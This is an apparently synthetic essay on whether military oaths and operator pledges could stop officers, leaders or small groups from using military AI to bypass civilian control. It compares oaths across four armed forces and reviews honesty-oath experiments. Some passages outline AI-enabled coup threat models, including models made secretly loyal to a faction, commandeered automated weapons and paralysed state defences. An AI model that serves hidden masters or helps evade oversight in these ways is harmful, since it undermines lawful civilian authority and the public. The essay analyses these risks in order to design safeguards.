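# Military oaths and pledges as a safeguard for civilian control of AI systems

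## Civilian control of the military and the ways AI could be used to bypass it

Civilian control of the military means that the armed forces are subordinate to lawful civilian authority. In a democracy, that authority acts under a constitution and answers to voters, the legislature and the courts. States protect civilian control with statutes, budgets, divided commands and a separate criminal law for soldiers. They also ask members of the armed forces for a personal commitment, called a pledge here, which may be a sworn oath, a signed undertaking or acceptance of a professional code.

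Armed forces now use artificial intelligence for part of their work. In the war on Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, and AI tools helped their planners synthesise intelligence, rank targets and build strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). This use is set to grow. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new four-star headquarters for unmanned forces to reach initial capability by October 2027.

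A person with some control over a military AI system could use or alter it to escape the civilian authority or legal limits that should govern it. An officer, an elected leader or a contractor may be responsible for such a bypass, or no single person may be. The question is whether pledges by officers and operators can prevent a bypass. Operators are the people, military or civilian, who run, configure or maintain a military AI system or approve its output. No armed force appears to have adopted an oath written for AI, so such a pledge is still a proposal.

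### Loyalty to a constitution and obedience to a government

American officers swear to support and defend the Constitution, not a president or a party. The difference usually doesn't matter in practice, because the Constitution puts an elected civilian at the head of the armed forces, and an officer who carries out that person's orders is keeping the oath. The duty to obey conflicts with the oath when the elected leader orders something that the Constitution forbids, or that the officer suspects it forbids.

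In *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, Maurer, a law professor and retired US Army lawyer, imagines a general whom the president orders to use troops at home. The order looks lawful, but government lawyers give contradictory advice, and the general believes the operation will infringe citizens' liberties. If he refuses, he risks a court-martial and rejects civilian control, which is part of the Constitution he swore to defend. If he obeys, he may help violate rights that the same oath covers. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told congressional investigators in 2021 that the military executes lawful orders, and that "therein lie some judgment calls".

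An officer who has sworn an oath to a constitution knows that he does not serve a person, but he does not know who decides what the constitution requires when people disagree. Maurer finds no definitive answer in the constitutional text, the statutes or military criminal law.

### Two accounts of why soldiers obey

Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State*, a 1950s book that American war colleges still teach, describes a bargain in which civilians give officers autonomy within a separate professional sphere, the expert "management of violence". In return, officers stay out of politics and accept civilian decisions. Huntington called this objective control. He thought once a government starts to weigh its officers' political loyalties, it cares less about their competence.

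The bargain gives an officer with a doubtful order little room. On Maurer's strict reading of Huntington, the officer presumes the order lawful, says nothing about its wisdom to the press or Congress, offers the president workable options and executes the one the president picks. Huntington accepted that an order might be illegal, but he thought judges should decide such questions and that the officer in any event owed "a considerable presumption of validity" to the civilian's opinion. Judges rarely rule before an operation starts, so in practice the officer mostly relies on the presumption.

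The political scientist Risa Brooks, whom Maurer cites, objects that separating military expertise from politics may discourage the introspection officers need to stay apolitical. AI also weakens Huntington's bargain, in which officers earn their autonomy by having expertise that civilians lack. Engineers at private companies, who never entered into that bargain, now have much of the expertise on which military AI depends. *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, published in War on the Rocks, anticipates broadly similar "jurisdictional threats to the profession of arms" and new difficulties for civilian oversight.

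Feaver (2003), in *Armed servants*, takes a less flattering view of the soldier. He treats civil-military relations as a principal-agent problem: the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you do, to do what you want. Civilians are the principals and the military is the agent. An agent "works" when it does the job by the civilians' criteria and "shirks" when it follows its own preferences. Obedience is not automatic on this view. It depends on whether officers expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour. In a stripped-down form (Feaver's own game has more moves), an officer shirks when

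b > d × p × c

where b is what the officer gains by shirking, d the chance that civilians detect it, p the chance that they punish it once they know, and c the cost of the punishment.

A pledge, if it has any effect, adds k to the right-hand side, where k is the guilt and damage to reputation that come from breaking one's word. The officer now shirks only when b > (d × p × c) + k. The pledge matters most when detection is unlikely (small d), because the threat of punishment is then weak and k is nearly the only deterrent. An AI system lowers d if civilians cannot inspect its workings, and raises d if it logs every instruction and sends the log to someone outside the chain of command.

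The incentives that normally keep officers in line work against lawful conduct when the principal is the one breaking the law. A president who gives an unlawful order also controls the monitoring and much of the punishment, so an officer who refuses is penalised. Feaver described a "civil-military problematique", in which a society arms an institution for its own protection and then has to fear it. Maurer calls the reverse case the "inverted problematique", in which the armed institution may come to think it must protect society from its elected leaders. He also criticises Feaver's model for reducing many individuals to a few rational actors and leaving out personal motives, relationships and reputations. That simplification is fair for most purposes, but it is a serious problem for judging pledges, which can only work by influencing individuals.

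### The people around a military AI system

US policy already separates some of the roles. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 places duties on those who authorise the use of autonomous weapons, direct their use or operate them, all of whom must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Its 2023 text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it appears to leave out software that only recommends targets. Two further roles are those of the integrator, who connects an AI model to military data and equipment, and the company that trains the model.

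| Role | What they control | What a refusal would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising civilian | Permission to field the system, and the purposes it may serve | Withholding or withdrawing approval |
| Commander | Missions, and whether to act on the system's recommendations | Declining to give the order |
| Operator | Settings, inputs, upkeep, approval of individual outputs | Declining to run the system or approve a result |
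| Integrator | Links between model, data and weapons; user permissions | Declining to build or change a link |
| Model company | Training, built-in limits, updates | Declining to train or supply a version |

One recent arrangement included most of these roles. Anthropic trained the Claude models, Palantir integrated them, and military staff operated the resulting system. Before a contract dispute ended the arrangement, Claude reached classified users largely through Palantir's Maven platform, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command uses Maven.

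CSET's *Beyond Targeting* recommends that other commands copy the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where operators and software engineers develop decision-support software together. This probably makes the software better, but it may also let an engineer outside the chain of command change what a commander sees. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" exercising authority for a lawful objective.

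The same memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially modify it, without the government's knowledge and approval. There is a good democratic reason for this, since companies are unelected and one that could switch off a weapon in wartime could itself bypass civilian control. But the rule also removes a party that might have refused to support an unlawful use, which leaves more of the burden of refusing on people inside government.

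How many such people will remain is disputed. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues against the assumption that machines simply replace people. It says computers created work because somebody had to design applications, build infrastructure and repair faults. The article draws on David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's missile-defence programme. He recalled that programmers travelled by helicopter to Navy ships to modify software in the field. If that pattern holds, automation shifts the ability to refuse from people who fire weapons to people who write and maintain software, many of whom are contractors who have sworn no officer's oath. Parnas cautioned, however, that a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for anyone to fix the software.

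### Four kinds of bypass

Officers may bypass their civilian leaders. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) examines two American cases in which it finds little doubt that officers were insubordinate: Douglas MacArthur's conduct under President Truman during the Korean War, and Colin Powell's role in defeating President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Neither general attempted a coup, but each had enough public standing for his resistance to hurt the president politically. An officer with an AI system might not need that standing. He could, for instance, have a technician loosen a setting so that the system treats strikes requiring political approval as routine. A pledge is easiest to keep in such a case, because a technician who refuses has both the law and the civilian leadership on his side.

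A civilian leader may use the military unlawfully. Maurer's main example is the second half of 2020, when the Trump administration wanted to use troops at home for purposes ranging from riot control to election security. Senior officers resisted because they thought the plans violated constitutional protections of assembly and expression. He sees the same problem in the deployment of Marines and the California National Guard to Los Angeles in 2025, though he says it is too soon to know what senior officers thought of it. These orders are disputed, not proven bypasses of civilian control, and officers should expect to face roughly this kind of case. An AI version might be an order to use a foreign-intelligence model against the president's domestic opponents. But an officer who refuses a lawful order, mistakenly believing it unlawful, has bypassed the civilian leadership, as MacArthur did.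 A pledge meant to guard against lawless presidents would therefore encourage insubordination among generals if it made refusal too easy.

A small group may have privileged access to the system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), drawing on work by Davidson, Finnveden and colleagues on AI-enabled coups, describes how an actor with primary control over an advanced AI system could seize a state. The group might build or exploit systems that follow illegal instructions, either because they are poorly specified or because they are secretly loyal to someone other than their apparent masters. It might hack and commandeer automated military systems, develop weapons in secret, or paralyse the state's defences before resistance could mobilise. No real case of this scenario has come to light. It is a difficult case for pledges because few people are involved, and the plotters may have chosen all of them.

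Decisions may also pass from people to machines without anyone intending it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says that as people hand over more tasks, from analysing intelligence to choosing targets, they cannot supervise everything the AI does and have to trust it. A contributor to The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide on target recommendations that he "neither built nor reviewed" and cannot fully audit, but must answer for. Each step towards this can look sensible. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders who compare human operators with AI will conclude that AI is faster and perhaps cheaper, and should replace the humans.

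After such a drift, the minister still signs the authorisation and the commander still presses "approve", but neither decides very much. Nobody has given an unlawful order, so a promise to refuse unlawful orders does not apply. A pledge would help here only if it included a positive duty, such as reporting that one can no longer judge what one is approving.

### What a pledge needs in order to work

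Governments rule through soldiers, police and intelligence officers, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) counts the ability of those people to refuse certain orders among the things that tie a state to its population. It warns that AI could weaken the tie by automating their work. A pledge is an attempt to strengthen that discretion and to point it towards the law. For it to stop a bypass, five conditions have to hold together:

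1. A pledged person is present, in a role through which the bypass has to pass.
2. That person recognises the bypass for what it is. The technician who changes a setting may see only a routine ticket.
3. The person is willing to refuse, in spite of orders, loyalty to comrades and the likely punishment.
4. The person is able to refuse, meaning that the system does not simply carry on without them.
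5. Enough others join in. One technician may be enough if he holds the only key. Stopping a coup across several cities takes many people, each of whom has to guess what the rest will do.

The fourth condition depends partly on designers' choices. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can permit human disobedience at all, and suggests that if a system is too risky to permit it, we should question whether to build it.

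Because every condition has to hold, their probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five has an 80% chance of holding given that those before it do. The pledge then stops the bypass about 33% of the time (0.8 to the fifth power). If a perfectly worded oath made every signatory certain to be willing and changed nothing else, the figure would rise only to about 41%. If the first condition fails because a machine does the work and no pledged person is there, the figure falls to zero.

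## What military oaths and codes require, and what a pledge on AI would add

Most of the people who could stop a bypass of civilian control have already sworn an oath. The wording varies by country and, in the United States, also by rank.

### Oaths in four armed forces

American officers swear to support and defend the Constitution, to bear it "true faith and allegiance", and to discharge the duties of their office. The U.S. Army's *Oath of Commissioned Officers* contains no promise to obey anyone. Congress requires the same oath from appointed civil servants, so a Pentagon official who approves an AI system has normally sworn the same oath as the general who uses it.

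Enlisted personnel also swear to support and defend the Constitution, but they add a promise to obey the president and the officers above them, "according to regulations and the Uniform Code of Military Justice" (the criminal law of the American forces). Congress added the reference to the Constitution to the U.S. Code's *Enlistment oath* in 1962. Before then, recruits swore allegiance to the United States and promised to serve it faithfully against its enemies.

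The Bulwark's *What Americans Should Understand About the Military Disobeying Illegal Orders* infers from the two texts that officers check orders are lawful before passing them down, and enlisted soldiers obey the lawful orders that reach them. Enlisted soldiers must still refuse unlawful orders, but the main responsibility lies with officers. With AI, the officers' check may be missed, because the person who changes a system's settings may be a sergeant or a contractor acting on an instruction that no officer has reviewed. A president can also bypass the officers. Dunlap notes in *Return to Sender?* that a president can lawfully give orders directly to military personnel, outside the formal chain of command.

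American military officers generally do not swear to obey anyone, but National Guard officers do. Under the U.S. Code's *Appointment oath*, in the 2002 edition, they swear to defend the federal and state constitutions and to obey the president and their governor. The oath has no rule for when the president and governor disagree.

British Army recruits swear loyalty to a person, promising to be faithful to King Charles III and his heirs and to obey all orders of the King and of "the generals and officers set over me". Officer cadets at Sandhurst take the same oath, according to the British Army's *First Officer Cadets swear oath of allegiance to the King*. Read literally, the oath would require them to follow the King against Parliament. In practice, the King can declare war only on the advice of ministers, according to The Royal Family, the monarchy's official website, and British military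 law punishes disobedience only when the command is lawful. Royal Navy sailors have never had to swear an oath. Nothing suggests that they are less obedient to ministers than soldiers are, so the oath probably does little to keep the British forces under civilian control.

The German pledge, as printed by Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus, is a single sentence in which soldiers promise to serve the Federal Republic loyally and to defend bravely the right and freedom of the German people. Short-term volunteers make it as a solemn pledge, and career soldiers swear it as an oath. The text mentions neither obedience nor the constitution. Humanistische Union's *Ein problematischer Eid* argues that German soldiers should at last swear to the constitution, and for contrast it quotes the old East German oath, which included "unconditional obedience" to superiors.

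German law supplies the limits on obedience that the pledge leaves out. An engineer battalion's training slides, the Bundeswehr's *Befehl und Gehorsam*, sort orders by what a soldier should do with them:

- A soldier must obey a lawful order.
- A soldier must also obey an order that breaks a regulation, a law outside the criminal code or a minor rule of international law.
- A soldier may refuse an order that violates human dignity, serves no military purpose or makes unreasonable demands.
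- A soldier must refuse an order whose execution would be a crime or a serious breach of international law.

The rule for doubtful cases is "obey first, then complain". The slides give the example of a squad leader who tells a driver to cross a junction at a red light. Running the light is normally only a traffic offence, so the order binds the driver unless someone is likely to die. Switching off an AI system's log might well be only a breach of regulations. If so, a German soldier ordered to do it would have to obey and complain afterwards, by which time part of the record would be missing.

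The wider doctrine, *Innere Führung* (roughly "inner leadership"), treats the soldier as a "citizen in uniform" who keeps his basic rights and his conscience. The Bundeswehr's *Innere Führung*, the regulation that sets out the doctrine, explains it through German history. The army of the Weimar Republic was a state within the state, and its successor, whose soldiers swore personal loyalty to Hitler, became a compliant instrument of Nazism. The doctrine therefore places the military under elected politicians and also requires soldiers to think for themselves. According to the Bundeswehr's *Leadership Development and Civic Education*, soldiers must refuse unlawful commands, parliament must approve armed operations, and anyone in the forces can write directly to a parliamentary commissioner.

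German courts have given these ideas some force. In *BGH 1 StR 554/08* (2009), a case about mock hostage-takings in which superiors degraded recruits, the Bundesgerichtshof held that a soldier who is convinced that an order is criminal must object or refuse. The Federal Administrative Court had gone further in 2005, in the case of a major who refused to work on a software project because he feared it would support the war in Iraq. It ruled that conscience limits the duty to obey, and Ethik und Militär's *Innere Führung* (2019) treats the decision as confirming the doctrine. American law offers no such protection, since under the US Manual for Courts-Martial, which Dunlap quotes, a person's conscience, religion or philosophy cannot excuse disobedience of a lawful order.

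Chinese soldiers swear obedience to the Communist Party. In the 2018 version of the regulations, they promised first to obey the Party's leadership, then to serve the people and obey orders. Xinhua's *中央军委主席习近平签署命令* (2025) reported that Xi Jinping had signed new regulations that revised the rules on oath-taking from April 2025. The Party also has its own organisations inside the armed forces, and Xinhua's *China unveils regulations on Party organization elections within military* (2026) describes new rules for their internal elections. A Chinese officer who gave the Party's leaders sole control of a military AI system would arguably be keeping his oath, while an American officer who did the same for a president's party would be breaking his.

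| Oath or pledge | Loyalty to | Obedience to | If law and superior conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| US officer | Constitution | Nobody named | Presume orders lawful; refuse those that are clearly unlawful |
| US enlisted | Constitution | President and officers, within military law | The same, though officers should have screened the order |
| British soldier | Monarch and heirs | Monarch, generals and officers | Military law limits the duty to lawful commands; the oath has no such limit |
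| German soldier | Federal Republic, right and freedom of the people | Nobody named; a statute adds the duty | Refuse crimes; obey lesser illegalities and complain |
| Chinese soldier (2018) | Party, people and country | Party leadership and orders | No promise that places law above the Party |

### Who decides what the oath requires

In September 2022, eight former US defense secretaries and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff signed an open letter, War on the Rocks' *To Support and Defend* (2022), with sixteen principles of civilian control. The letter says that the military must refuse an illegal or unconstitutional order, and that senior leaders must make sure any order from the president is legal. But the military must carry out a legal order even if it thinks the order is foolish, because elected civilians "have the right to be wrong". Feaver and Flournoy (2022), in *Let's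 Stop Being Cavalier About Civilian Control of the Military*, defended the letter as a remarkable consensus on what the rule of law needs, though Peter Feaver was not a neutral judge because he had helped to organise it.

Dunlap, a retired major general and Air Force lawyer, accepts much of this but thinks the letter could mislead junior troops. He points out that officers also accept a commission from the president, which requires them to follow the president's orders, and that the oath gives them no "carte blanche" to interpret the Constitution for themselves. Under military law, a subordinate may infer that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, and anyone who disobeys does so at his own peril. The letter describes a regular order in which several offices review a proposal. Dunlap says this happens in Washington, while troops in the field are expected to comply immediately.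 He expects faster, more technological wars to leave even less time for questions.

He also doubts that judges will settle the matter. In *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973), which followed the shooting of students at Kent State University, the Supreme Court declined to supervise the training, weapons and standing orders of a military force. An AI system's settings look much like standing orders, so an officer who waits for a court to rule on them may never get a ruling.

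The Bulwark puts more weight on the officer's judgement. It reads the missing promise of obedience as deliberate, and compares officers to circuit breakers who must stop unlawful orders from reaching the ranks. By contrast, Thibeau (2025) argues in *Americans Should Not Tolerate an Unruly Military Elite* that the Constitution matters to an officer mainly because it places the military under elected leaders, so an officer keeps the oath by following their orders. It is "not a license for generals to play philosopher-kings". He adds that generals are selective, raising constitutional objections under a president who threatens the defence establishment but not when ordered into another foreign war. His evidence for this is thin, since it rests on the conduct of two generals, but the worry is reasonable because officers could act on their politics under any pledge that leaves room for judgement.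 Thibeau's reading is also incomplete, because he writes only about lawful orders and gives an officer no guidance on an unlawful one.

Joyner and Bracknell (2022) argue in *They Make You Take an Oath to the Constitution* that the oath is necessary but insufficient, and that both sides expect too much of it. Their best evidence is the detention of prisoners at Guantanamo Bay. The Supreme Court found fault with the government's detention procedures in 2004. The Pentagon created tribunals to comply, and the Court rejected those in 2006. Congress then passed a law to authorise new ones, and the Court found that law partly unconstitutional in 2008. At each step officers were acting unconstitutionally, presumably in good faith and with lawyers to advise them. Since the Supreme Court took four years to work out the answer, a captain who doubts whether an AI instruction is constitutional is unlikely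 to work it out quickly.

Joyner and Bracknell also discuss Terrence Lakin, an Army doctor and lieutenant colonel who refused to deploy to Afghanistan in 2010 because he sincerely but wrongly believed that Barack Obama was not eligible to be president. Lakin invoked the Constitution, but a court-martial sent him to prison. They think this was right because a lieutenant colonel has no authority to decide who is president. An operator with Lakin's beliefs and the only key to an air-defence system could do much more harm than a doctor who refuses to deploy. Joyner and Bracknell conclude that Congress should write safeguards into law if it fears an erratic president, and should impeach him if he breaks his oath.

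### General Milley and the launch procedure

An American general reportedly improvised something close to a pledge on a weapons system. According to *Peril* (2021), by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, General Milley summoned senior officers of the Pentagon's command centre on 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd attacked the Capitol. He went through the procedure for launching nuclear weapons, told them to follow it whatever anyone said, and reminded them that he was part of it. He then asked each officer in turn to confirm that they had understood. Woodward and Costa write that Milley considered this an oath.

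Milley told the Senate later that year that he had only reminded his staff of existing procedures. He said he was outside the chain of command but inside the chain of communication, and had not tried to insert himself into the decision. By his account, the meeting was a safeguard against anyone who might try to skip a lawful procedure.

Critics thought Milley had placed himself between an elected president and the weapons. Thibeau accuses him of subverting the chain of command in those weeks. Dunlap quotes the political scientist Kori Schake, who wrote about Milley's conduct more generally. She argued that an unsound president endangers democracy, but so does a military that thinks it can judge elected leaders' authority. Joyner and Bracknell share Milley's fears and are reluctant to judge him harshly, but they also think civilians should make such judgements.

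The 2022 signatories, five of whom had held Milley's job, called it best practice to include the chairman in the chain of communication. Dunlap replies that by statute the president "may" communicate through the chairman, and that the chairman cannot exercise command. A president could therefore have left Milley out, and officers who kept their promise to Milley would then have been holding up an order over a step the president was free to omit. Milley could defensibly ask them to respect the procedure, but if he also asked them to insist on his own part in it, he went beyond what the law gave him.

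A pledge on AI would have the same problem if a commander wrote it during a crisis. A legislature or a civilian minister should issue the text publicly and well in advance, so that nobody can suspect an officer of recruiting personal followers.

### What military AI principles ask of individuals

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020: its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" is closest to a personal duty, because personnel must use appropriate judgement and care and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. "Traceable" means that relevant personnel should have an adequate understanding of the technology and that others can audit the methods used. NATO's members agreed on a similar list in 2021, which makes lawfulness a separate principle and calls for clear human responsibility.

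Both lists mostly address accidents. "Governable" systems, for example, are ones that people can disengage or deactivate when they show unintended behaviour, but an AI system that a faction has configured to serve its own ends is behaving as the faction intended. NATO's lawfulness principle would cover this misuse, but neither list covers who may instruct a system, what an operator should do if the wrong person does so, or how elected civilians would find out. The Pentagon presented its principles as building on existing duties under the Constitution and the law of war, so it may have assumed that the oath already dealt with these questions, though the quarrel over Milley shows that the oath leaves much unsettled.

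No armed force appears to have turned either list into a personal pledge. The nearest equivalent is a civilian pledge published in 2018 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, in which researchers and companies promised not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. That pledge concerns whether machines should decide to kill, so a signatory could help a general hide a targeting program from his minister without breaking it.

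### A worked pledge

Suppose a ministry wants its operators to promise: "I will uphold civilian control of AI." Nobody could check whether they had kept it. An operator who helps a president to use a system at home and one who blocks him could both claim to have done so. A usable pledge would name acts that leave a trace, for instance:

1. **Changes.** I will not alter who can use the system, its instructions or its limits without written authorisation from the office named here, and I will record every change.
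2. **Logs and shutdown.** I will not disable, edit or erase the logs, and I will not disable the means of shutting the system down.
3. **Reporting.** If anyone, including a superior, asks me to break these promises, I will report it within a day to the inspector general and the legislature's defence committee.
4. **Judgement.** I will report when I can no longer judge the outputs that I am asked to approve.

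These duties mostly require an operator to check an authorisation or a record, which is much easier than interpreting a constitution. The table shows how each duty relates to the four kinds of bypass.

| Duty | Officers evade civilian leaders | A civilian leader acts unlawfully | A small group has privileged access | Decisions drift to machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Strong | Weak, as the leader can authorise the change | Works if an outsider has to make the change | No help |
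| Logs and shutdown | Preserves evidence | Preserves evidence if outsiders can read it | Works if the group doesn't control the logs | Shows how little people review |
| Reporting | Strong | Works if the report leaves the executive | Needs one insider to break ranks | No help, as nobody attempts anything |
| Judgement | Little help | Little help | Little help | Direct help |

The duty on changes works best against misuse by officers. A technician told to reclassify strikes only has to check whether the named office has signed the change, without judging the strikes themselves. The duty is nearly useless against a lawless president, who can have the change signed properly. A second signature from outside the executive would help, but only a law could require one.

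A pledge by operators can also come too late. If the people who train a model make it secretly loyal to a small group before delivery, operators can keep every promise and still run a system that serves that group. The model company's engineers would therefore have to make the promise too. It would add most for them, because they may not already have a duty to the Constitution. The 2022 signatories wrote that all civilians must support and defend it, but Dunlap answers that American law imposes no such general duty.

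The duty on logs and shutdown protects a means of stopping the system without letting each operator decide when to use it. If operators could decide, an officer like Lakin could cite the pledge to justify stopping the system on his own judgment. An absolute ban on interrupting the logs is easy to check, but maintenance sometimes requires an interruption, and people who have to break a promise every month soon stop taking it seriously. It would be better to allow scheduled interruptions that a second person witnesses and records. Changes to the system's settings need a similar allowance, because an air-defence crew under attack cannot wait for a minister to approve them. The named office would have to approve a range of wartime settings beforehand.

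Reports need to go to someone the offender doesn't control. Federal law forbids anyone to restrict American service members from communicating with a member of Congress, and German soldiers can go to their parliamentary commissioner. The pledge would need to give a contractor's staff a comparable channel.

The duty on judgement is the hardest to verify, because people rarely notice when they stop thinking about what they approve. If the logs show that an operator approved 400 targets in an hour, he spent an average of nine seconds on each, and an inspector can ask him what he checked in that time.

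The force of all four duties still depends on their legal standing. If the pledge is only a private promise, a superior can order an operator to switch off the logs, and the operator must choose between keeping his promise and obeying an order that military law lets him presume lawful. Under the American manual, his promise would not excuse disobedience. If a statute or a minister's standing order contains the same duties, a colonel who tells him to break them exceeds his authority, and the operator can cite the rule when he refuses.

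## Whether taking an oath changes what people do

A pledge protects civilian control only if making it changes how an operator behaves. In Feaver's terms, an operator who breaks it must suffer something beyond the expected punishment. Psychologists and economists have measured how promises affect small frauds. For soldiers, the evidence is mostly historical, and the best-known case is the oath German officers swore to Hitler.

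### How a promise could influence an operator

Suppose an officer tells a technician to reclassify some strikes as routine, and the technician has promised to change no settings without written authorisation.

The promise may affect the technician's self-image. According to self-concept maintenance theory, people cheat only as far as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. He could normally tell himself that the change is a formality, but this is harder to believe if he has promised not to make that change.

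Someone who has taken an oath may also fear the shame of breaking it, especially if colleagues heard him take it. *Truth-telling under Oath* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019) reports that social psychologists have found commitments to be stronger when people make them freely, in public or in writing.

Someone who takes a pledge may simply learn a rule from it, such as that a change needs a signature. An ordinary written instruction could also teach him the rule, so any benefit from clarity doesn't depend on an oath.

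Finally, training may turn the promise into a habit. A technician who has checked for a signature a thousand times will probably look for one again without deciding to. Jacquemet and colleagues describe a loosely relevant 1972 field experiment in which 44% of strangers gave the researcher a dime if he had first asked them for the time, compared with 11% if he had not. But one small favour is very different from years of drill, and the main oath experiments don't test habit because their participants swear once and face temptation soon afterwards.

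### Experiments on honesty oaths

The largest experiment, reported in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), compared 21 oaths among 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in 2025 as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then reported their income and paid 35% of the reported sum as a tax that went to the Red Cross, so they could keep more money by reporting less.

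People who took no oath reported 82.3% of their income on average, and people who took one reported 86.2%. The standardised effect, which divides the difference between groups by the spread of individual results, was 0.09. Researchers usually call 0.2 small. The average hides a good deal of variation between wordings, as these six conditions show:

| Wording | Average share of income reported | People who under-reported |
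|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Plain promise of "honest information in this study" | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| The same, naming the report of income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| The same, adding that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| The same, sworn "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| The same, "to earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 82.7% | 28.8% |

Ten of the 21 oaths had a statistically significant effect, raising the share of income reported by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The most effective oath named the exact act and cut the tax lost from 21.9% to 11.6%. Swearing on one's honour had no credible effect, nor did appeals to trust, empathy or good character. Zickfeld and colleagues think the successful oaths worked by removing ambiguity about what honesty required.

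This supports a pledge about logs and settings over one about "civilian control", and it is discouraging for military oaths, which rely heavily on honour and solemn language. In IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025), Sebastian Hafenbrädl, one of the researchers, similarly advises employers to avoid general pledges and spell out the behaviour they want. But the evidence for specific wording is weaker than the table suggests. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Zickfeld and colleagues found that no wording did significantly better than the plain promise. Their participants were also anonymous and online, and honour may matter more to soldiers who take an oath in front of others.

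How people took the oath mattered less. Overall, retyping it worked about as well as ticking a box, although the best oath gained 12.6 points when people retyped it and 5.0 when they ticked a box. People who swore just before reporting their income declared 87.4% of it, against 85.0% for those who swore before the sorting task. A ministry could therefore print the relevant duty on the form that a technician fills in to change a setting, instead of relying on a ceremony years earlier. It should test the wording first, because the behavioural scientists who helped choose the 21 oaths could not predict which would work best.

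Zickfeld and colleagues did not test whether the same words would have worked as a reminder, without a promise. Jacquemet and colleagues came closer to separating the two. In their game, one player, the sender, saw the roll of a die and reported the number to another player, and a false message could earn money. Each of the 240 senders made four decisions. Half read neutral instructions, and half read instructions that called a false message a lie. Within each half, the experimenters invited 60 senders to sign an oath to tell the truth, and nearly all did.

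| Instructions | Messages that were lies, no oath | Messages that were lies, oath |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 34.2% | 30.4% |
| A lie is called a lie | 25.4% | 17.1% |

Under neutral instructions, the oath's effect on lying was too small to distinguish from chance. When the instructions explicitly labelled lies as lies, the oath roughly halved the odds of lying, after adjustment for the payoffs and other factors. A promise therefore seems to reduce lying more than a reminder alone, at least when lying is clearly labelled. In another version, where each person made only one decision, the oath also reduced lying under neutral instructions, so the label may not be essential.

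The time people took to decide suggests why the oath did little under neutral instructions. People who had sworn and then lied took a median of 37 seconds to send the false message, against 31 seconds for liars who had not sworn. If those who had sworn had not realised they were lying, the oath should not have slowed them. Jacquemet and colleagues think these people recognised the lie but assumed that the experimenter allowed it. Similarly, an operator might hesitate over a change to the targeting software and then make it because his commander seems to approve.

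Other experiments mostly find modest effects. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* reports that lies fell from 56% to 41% of messages when researchers offered future managers an oath, though the drop was not quite significant at the usual 5% level. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a standardised effect of 0.13 across its studies, though in one of them the oath made people less honest. Zickfeld and colleagues cite a review of 124 earlier results that found an average effect of 0.27, which fell to as little as 0.14 after a correction for journals' preference for positive findings.

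Researchers disagree about whether oaths influence determined cheats. In *Who'll stop lying under oath?* (2020), Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues found fewer partial liars under oath in tax games, but no change in the number of chronic liars. If this holds for soldiers, a pledge would restrain a technician who might go along with a plot, but not the colonel who planned it. The larger study by Zickfeld and colleagues is more encouraging, since the most effective oath cut the share of people who declared no income from 9.4% to 4.8%. Participants in both studies had little in common with people planning a coup, so the results may not apply to them.

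An oath can also affect people who rely on someone else's word. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath* (2015), Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues had all the players in a coordination game sign an oath to tell the truth. Successful coordination rose by nearly 50%, and players trusted each other's messages more. This matters for operators who will refuse an order only if they believe their colleagues will refuse too.

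### Two findings that failed

Two well-known results once made honesty look much easier to promote. In a 2008 experiment, Mazar, Amir and Ariely asked some students to recall the Ten Commandments and others to recall ten books they had read at school. The students then reported how many number puzzles they had solved, and some had an opportunity to cheat. Among those who could cheat, students who had recalled the Commandments claimed an average of 2.77 puzzles and those who had recalled books claimed 4.22, a standardised effect of 0.48.

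Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 people. In the main analysis, people who recalled the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved an average of 0.11 more puzzles than people who did not, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Thinking about morality in general apparently does not stop people cheating. Because the experiment contained no promise, it provides little evidence about oaths themselves. But the result is evidence against a pledge meant to work mainly by putting soldiers in a moral frame of mind.

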